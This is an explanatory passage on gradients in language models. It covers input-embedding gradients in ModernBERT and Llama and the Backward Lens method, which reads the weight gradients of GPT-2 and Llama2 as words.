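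### Gradients in language models

A language model's tokens are discrete, so the nearest equivalent of an input gradient is the gradient with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the input. The web post *Gradient Descent on Token Input Embeddings* computes such gradients in ModernBERT-large for the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____". The loss compares the model's prediction for this prompt with its prediction when "neigh" replaces "bark".

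The gradients had a cosine of about −0.01 with the embeddings of their own tokens, so they did not resemble their input even though the model was trained. This is because ModernBERT normalises the embeddings before its first layer, and the gradient that comes back through layer normalisation has practically no component along the normalisation's input, whether or not the model is trained.

Following the gradient for 500 steps moved "bark" more towards "neigh" than towards any other token. However, the cosine with that direction was only about 0.3, and "bark" remained the nearest token. The post describes this example as contrived and an outlier. In Llama-3.2-1B, where the search started from random embeddings, the predictions came to match the target, but the nearest tokens remained nonsense. Embeddings can therefore produce the desired output without corresponding to a meaningful prompt.

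Weight gradients are easier to read. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) examined the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. For a prompt of n tokens, each weight matrix's gradient is a sum of n outer products, one for each token's input to the layer and its error signal, so its rank is at most n. Across 100 prompts, the rank was exactly n in over 98.5 percent of cases in every layer except the last, where it was one. The sum reveals the directions that the inputs span, but does not by itself separate one token's input from another's.

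Katz and colleagues read these vectors as words by applying the model's output layer to them. Each block contains two weight matrices. The researchers treated the first matrix's gradient as a combination of the layer's inputs, which training adds to or subtracts from the weights. They treated the second matrix's gradient as a combination of error signals, which move the block's output towards the desired answer. In one example, they computed the gradient for making the model complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris". After they reversed the sign, the second matrix's error signals corresponded to "Paris" in most layers. Some corresponded to related words such as "Macron", and many in the early layers had no clear meaning.

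In a language model, the backward pass starts at the top of the network with the probability-weighted average of all the tokens' output vectors minus the correct token's vector. This is the same mixture of templates as in an image classifier without hidden layers. Skip connections carry this vector to the lower layers largely intact. The error signal therefore resembles the desired answer more than the prompt. The weight gradient multiplies this signal by the prompt's activations.
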